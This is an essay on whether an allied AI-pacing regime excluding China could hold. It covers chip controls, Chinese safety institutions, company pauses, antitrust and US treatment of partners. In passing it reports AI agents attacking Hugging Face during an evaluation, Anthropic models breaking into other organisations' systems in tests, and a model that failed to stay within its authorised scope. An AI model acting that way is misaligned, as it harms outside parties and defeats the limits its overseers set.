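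Estimates of the American lead can differ because companies do not always release models as soon as they finish them, or to everyone at once. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January, gives it to selected partners in April and sells it to the public in July. If a Chinese laboratory releases an equally good model in November, the American lead is ten, seven or four months, depending on the starting date. A government worried about cyberattacks should care about the earliest date, while a company worried about losing customers should care about the last.

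The choice of Chinese models also affects the comparison. Researchers often study open models because anyone can test them. If Chinese laboratories keep their best models private, as Anthropic says they are starting to do, a comparison based on open models will make China look further behind than it is. Jin and colleagues describe some start-ups, such as Moonshot, becoming more open instead, so the size of this error probably varies by company.

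The lag may also depend on the task. A model trained on many answers copied from an American model may do well on similar test questions but poorly at carrying out a long cyberattack that requires it to adapt. The American lead could therefore be longer on cyber tasks than on general tests. A bloc would learn more from the cyber lead about the dangers it wants to delay, though the general lead might better predict who will build the next model.

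A lead in chips does not translate directly into a lead in AI development measured in months. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. But Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones, partly by using smuggled and rented chips and copying American models' outputs.

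The gap seems to have narrowed since the early years of the controls. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, wrote that most Chinese language models lagged "quite a bit" behind, although one of Moonshot's could match GPT-4 under certain conditions. That description is too loose to compare numerically with a 2026 estimate, but it casts doubt on any claim that the controls stopped China from catching up. It doesn't show whether China would have caught up sooner without them.

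### Whether China became less careful

China's formal AI rules grew in several respects, and they don't show that it responded to pressure by cutting safety work. In 2023 it introduced binding rules for AI services that generate text and images for the public. The final rules were milder than the draft published that April, and they exempted developers that did not offer their models to the Chinese public. American pressure may have contributed to this softening, but so might complaints from companies and worries about a weak economy.

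A Chinese technical standard from 2024 addressed some of the dangers that concern supporters of a frontier AI regime. Wasil and Durgin quote its instruction that companies treat "with caution" any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The standard is much more exact about censorship, telling companies to suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" requests in a row, or five in a day. An inspector could check compliance with that rule, but could hardly check whether a company had been cautious enough about a model that copies itself.

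In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself, and it did not impose binding safety requirements on Chinese developers.

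Some of its member organisations do test models, including for whether the models would help users make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good the tests were. They believe the experts behind the association are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. They are less sure about the government, which they think supported the association mostly to gain a voice in international discussions. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, China's leaders gave higher priority to using AI for economic growth.

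The association's origins are more direct evidence about the effects of exclusion than the chip controls are. In 2024 the United States, Britain and other countries agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes that did not include China. Wasil and Durgin noted at the time that China had not announced an institute of its own, but within a year it had one. Being outside the network did not turn China against safety institutions, and may have encouraged it to create one so that it would have a representative to send to meetings.

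Inclusion also helped. Singer and colleagues trace the association partly to the 2023 Bletchley summit, which China attended. They argue that by taking part in such events, prominent Chinese experts made AI safety a more legitimate concern for policymakers in China. This supports inviting China to discussions, although participants were not asked to slow down at Bletchley or in the network of institutes.

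Chinese laboratories' safety practices have improved less than the institutions around them. Anthropic reports that as of 2025, none of China's 13 leading laboratories had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was far more likely than American frontier models to answer dangerous requests in these areas. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and wants tighter controls, but its complaint is consistent with Singer and colleagues' more sympathetic account. China now has more people and documents devoted to catastrophic risks, but it still does little to make its companies act on them.

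That does not mean American pressure made Chinese laboratories careless. They may have started late, or seen safety tests as a cost customers would not pay for. Blaming the controls would require evidence that a laboratory had planned more safety work and then dropped it because of a chip shortage or an official demand for speed.

### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without the controls. The United States is a poor comparison because it had more chips and money from the start, and its laboratories also sped up over the same years. A steady gap between the two countries would be consistent with the controls having no effect, or with them making China try much harder while denying it the means to get ahead.

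The November rule may help separate these effects. It should hurt Chinese laboratories that rent chips abroad much more than those that train at home. If the first group starts releasing weaker models or publishing fewer safety tests than the second, the difference would roughly indicate how much the shortage matters. It would not measure the effect of anger or fear, because both groups work under the same government and read the same news.

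Isolating the effect of offending Beijing would require an American action that did so without taking anything from it. The San Francisco Declaration came close, but the chip rule followed a day later, so if Chinese AI budgets rise in 2027, it will be very hard to tell which of the two caused the increase.

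## Whether members would keep to their own limits

A jump in Chinese AI budgets in 2027 would end a regime only if its members responded by dropping their own limits, which they might also do for reasons that had little to do with China. No bloc has such limits yet, but since the summer of 2026 the American government and American companies have repeatedly had to decide whether to slow down. Those decisions are the best available evidence of what members would do.

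### Three ways restraint can fail

Members of a bloc can free-ride on one another, because a slower pace makes everyone safer but only those who slow down bear the losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bloc has four AI companies, and that each company's pause is worth 2 to each of the four but sets the pausing company back 5. If all four pause, each gains 8 and loses 5, for a net gain of 3. A company that continues while the other three pause gains 6 and loses nothing, and a company that pauses alone has a net loss of 3. All four would be better off under a rule that bound them all, but each would do best if it alone were exempt.

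China's absence doesn't cause that problem, but it does give members a permanent reason to ask for exemptions. A company that wants to train a bigger model can say that a Chinese laboratory is about to train one, and a regulator who cannot inspect that laboratory will find the claim hard to refute.

Members may also come to defend their lead, when the plan was to use it to make time for safety work. This makes it hard to find a good moment to slow down, because members can say that a short lead is too small to reduce and a long one too valuable to risk.

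### What Washington has said and signed

President Trump has argued both that the United States is too far ahead to slow down and that rules could make it fall behind. After his September summit with Xi, he ruled out "putting on brakes," citing the American lead: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters, according to CBS News.

In November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" super intelligence, his preferred term for AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). He has repeatedly warned that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). He also said in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad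 elements" that needed careful management, so he does not seem to object to every precaution. But a regime negotiated during his presidency would start with its most powerful member opposed to its purpose.

The closest thing to an American rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

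### China as an argument against rules at home

American companies used China to argue against regulation long before anyone proposed a bloc that would slow down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In a later essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, described the general rule in Washington as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

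Transformer's investigation draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write, so it does not independently support his view that Americans largely invented the race. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. However, the speeches and advertisements the investigation quotes are public, and it criticises Amodei among others.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the AI race to China, but it did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats the moratorium as the extreme case of what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. The China argument can therefore get a very broad exemption through one chamber of Congress, but it does not always prevail.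 Supporters were already making this argument when no regime excluded China, which suggests that exclusion would strengthen an existing excuse more than create a new one.

Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating would last, rules greatly slow companies down, and being ahead makes a country without safeguards more secure. He rejects all three assumptions. To counter the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months.

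That evidence also counts against a bloc. If a lead disappears in about a year whatever a country does, Washington can't keep its lead by abolishing safety rules, and its allies can't rely on that lead to give them time for safety work.

Some rules slow companies down more than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that model quality depends mainly on computing power, where the United States is well ahead, and estimates that the safety rules under discussion would add only 1 to 2 percent to costs. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that the estimate holds only if companies can separate safety work from the rest of development. Both articles are mostly about the cost of tests. Pacing imposes a delay that a company cannot shorten by hiring more evaluators, so an opponent of pacing could accept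 the low estimate and still object.

### What the companies did without a treaty

Anthropic's own policy makes an exception for competition from an unbound rival. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with such a policy judges for itself how far ahead it is, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

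Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back more than would be expected from that policy, though no treaty required them to.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Two weeks in the summer | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
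| Anthropic | Pretraining (the first large stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | More time for security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Its tools for detecting misuse need to improve |
| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to build later ones | 14 days for each model | To slow AI's improvement of itself |

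The details about OpenAI's two decisions come from Axios and Reuters, and most of the details about Anthropic's come from Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. OpenAI also slowed other development work after the attack, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

Holding back a release is a much weaker restraint than holding back training. A company that keeps its best model private loses sales, but its researchers can use the model to build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, repeats a claim by people familiar with debates inside both companies that the companies have unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale. If so, the public could see a slowdown while development continued at full speed. Anthropic's 14-day wait is short, but it addresses this problem.

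The pauses also look small compared with how fast the companies are moving. METR, a non-profit evaluator that studied Anthropic from the inside, found in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks in a year and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would still make 77 percent more progress than in a full year at the old speed (2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.77).

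The calls for pacing also did not stop companies from releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two stronger models on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google's behaviour looks like free-riding, although Amodei's essay was not binding on anyone.

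### Incidents, liability or the lead

Incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. It stopped training after its agents had attacked another company, and it shelved a model that had misbehaved in tests. Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain this way, because Amodei says that no incident, actual or suspected, caused it. But Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests earlier in the year, and those break-ins could still have made the company more careful months later.

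Liability is hard to separate from this, since the same break-in alarms both engineers and lawyers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so a company can face legal claims over a model it has not released. Both companies had also filed to sell shares to the public. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, suggests that companies are sometimes cautious before a share sale because they are unsure whether financial markets will approve, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. But investors also want new products, and Anthropic told them in its prospectus that a continuous series of overlapping releases was essential to staying at the frontier.

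A comfortable lead does not seem to explain the pauses. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead, yet Anthropic accepted one while Google was releasing one model after another. The American lead over China may have made the delay easier to accept, but it can't have been the main reason, because that lead was no larger in November than in the spring.

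Anthropic's wish to protect its lead may better explain how it used the delay. Its prospectus described the delay as a step to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Better protection helps safety, but it also keeps Chinese and American rivals from copying the company's work. A company defending its lead will readily accept a delay of this kind, but would be less willing to accept one that only gave outsiders time to study the model.

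These pauses show that companies can hold back for weeks while China is not bound to do the same. That is some evidence against the claim that an unbound rival makes all restraint impossible. But a bloc would have to hold back for a year or more, and most of the reasons for the 2026 pauses weaken with time. People forget an incident, and a company has less need to look careful once it has sold its shares.

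### Amodei's second essay and the bill before it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) gives an update on his September plan. Embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and he credits the White House accord with recommending similar steps for the whole industry. He also applauds the incident hotline with China but insists that Washington keep its export controls.

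The harder part is legislation. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the model and could block it. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, as bank supervisors work inside banks. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency would also set safety requirements for each level of capability and stop companies that did not meet them. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises the plan this way but considers it a scheme to hobble Anthropic's competitors.

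According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and China did not slow down, a 60-day wait would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead, and a 90-day wait between a quarter and a half. The lead would be gone after two to six generations of models. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. But members would still have to decide whether to keep waiting after the third or fourth generation, and Anthropic chose a wait of only 14 days for itself while no rival had to wait at all.

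Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Concern about a rival not bound by the same restrictions is therefore part of the case for pacing as well as the case against it, and it limits how far his own plan can go.

Many people who want stronger rules do not trust the companies to support them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, liked the essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted did little of what the essay recommends, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The draft bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not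 include everything the company wanted, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and rejects his defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino's explanation is plausible for a waiting period that Amodei had barely begun to describe. It is less convincing for the power to block models, because Anthropic had asked for that in general terms in June. The company can still prove its critics wrong. Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

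The evaluators have not had everything they were promised either. Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but says the companies are not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker. An ally or a Chinese official who wanted to know whether American companies were holding back would learn even less.

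### The antitrust obstacle

Free-riding would be easier to prevent if the companies could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement legally risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever the reason for it. Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could fall into this category, in which case a safety argument would probably not make it lawful. If a court saw the slowdown as part of a legitimate joint project, it would instead weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

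An agreement to do safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, is much safer legally than an agreement to slow down, but it does much less to prevent free-riding. Embedded evaluators avoid this legal risk because each company can admit them on its own.

In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. They claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). Google's releases that autumn suggest that any agreement did not work very well. The suit could still make executives reluctant even to praise one another's pauses in public, which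 would make one company's restraint less likely to encourage another's.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had already doubted their sincerity in September (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

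Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the law already allows companies to do more joint safety work than the debate implies. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end, so the law should protect them. But Clubic, which reports his view, also recalls that European carmakers worked together on reducing emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about $1 billion in fines. AI companies that wrote a shared safety standard might likewise come to treat it as the most any of them had to do.

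A statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Antitrust law is therefore a bigger problem for a pact among companies than for a regime among governments. But it rules out the company pact, which is the option that does not need the president's support.

### What the United States did to its partners

Allies would have to trust Washington to keep its side of the bargain, and in June 2026 it gave them a reason to doubt that it would. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality, according to National Law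 Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The US government worried that users could trick Fable 5 into helping them find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, whose reaction ended with "America First. Always." The suspension lasted about 18 days.

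Washington can evidently stop a frontier model very quickly. But the order did nothing to slow development, and it was aimed only at foreigners. Under O'Keefe's plan for an allied club, a member could lose access to frontier AI for breaking the rules. In June, companies in Britain and Japan lost access although their governments had broken no rules. An ally considering limits on its own developers in return for access to American models would now have to ask whether an order it had no say in could end that access.

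A partner that worries about this can hedge by using Chinese open models, because no government can switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. American companies may be turning to them too. Hot Air and Freedom Bunker both claim, in identical wording, that American firms have become dependent on Chinese open models that cost up to 30 times less to run. Both cite a congressional report from November without giving its title, and neither says how many firms switched or when, so the claim is weak evidence until someone identifies the report. If it is true, the lower price would be enough to explain the shift, and a bloc would face the same competition whether or not its companies slowed down.

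India is hedging more openly. It signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States in November, but it prefers flexible rules on AI to uniform international ones, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). It has also been building its own computing capacity and models since March 2024, more than two years before the June order. The programme is worth about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion, while Anthropic raised about 65 times as much in its share sale. At that scale India will not overtake anyone at the frontier, so its hedging threatens the bloc's enforcement more than the bloc's lead. India could refuse to apply the rules on chips or cloud computing, or work with both sides as Kazakhstan does. Hedging by the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea would matter much more, because the chip controls depend on their companies.

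### A gift to China or a stamp of approval

Opponents on the right say that any American slowdown would benefit China. Hot Air argues that pacing is impossible because China will not follow the same rules and no Chinese company would let Western auditors into its laboratories. Chinese companies probably would refuse auditors who answer to Washington. But the argument against a slowdown assumes that China's progress does not depend on America's. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

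Even a small effect of this kind would help. In the earlier calculation, a bloc with a 12-month lead delayed its AI by 12 months by going at half speed, assuming China kept to the members' full pace. If China's pace fell by a tenth because it had less to copy, the delay would rise to 15 months. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models, so the actual fall could be larger or close to nothing. If it is large, a company can also slow China by keeping its best model private, without slowing its own research.

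Critics on the other side think the companies would not really slow down. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposal would keep AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Approving models one at a time could then let companies carry on as before, with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced development until federal rules are in place.

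The two groups cannot both be right about the same policy, because pacing can give China the lead only if it slows American companies a lot. The evidence from 2026 better fits the view that pacing barely slows them. The companies' delays lasted weeks, one company was improving its models at twice its earlier speed, and the government had set no limit.

### What would make restraint hold

Restraint is most likely to last if a law applies it to every frontier company in the bloc at once, so that none loses ground to another by complying. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the chances of such a law in the United States may improve in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress. But Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. Evaluators would also need enough access to see whether companies were using unreleased models to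 build new ones, since cheating would be easiest to hide there.

Members would have to agree in advance on when China's progress justified an exemption. They could suspend the limits if their lead fell below a fixed number of months, as measured by evaluators with no stake in the result. A bloc with a nine-month lead and a floor of four months could lose five months before reaching the floor. That would allow one 90-day wait or two 60-day waits, if each wait delayed the next model by its full length and China did not slow down. Companies would still have a motive to exaggerate Chinese progress, and hawks would want to raise the floor as soon as the lead came near it. But with a written threshold, they would at least have to argue about evidence, whereas Anthropic's February policy leaves the company to judge what counts as a significant lead.

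Partners would need Washington to promise not to cut off their access without notice, a stated reason, and a way to appeal. Otherwise they would have good reason to keep Chinese models in reserve.

Rules between allies can do little to change the belief that the lead itself matters most. Members would have to want to slow down for their own reasons, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Such a motive doesn't depend on what China does, but governments can't produce it when needed, and it comes from the kind of incident the regime is supposed to prevent.

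Inviting China would weaken the case for exemptions only if members could verify its compliance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, a verifiable pause would need a way to confirm that rivals have stopped, agreed thresholds, and a body with the standing to call a halt. None of these exists. In *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project doubts that more research on verification would help much. It learned from its own attempt to set up a neutral body for identifying cyberattackers that getting rival states to commit is harder than working out what they should do.

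Anthropic will soon face a small test of its restraint. It has said it will extend the delay to its next model if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. If Google or a Chinese company has released a stronger model by then, an extension would put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and it would be better evidence of restraint than anything either company did in 2026.
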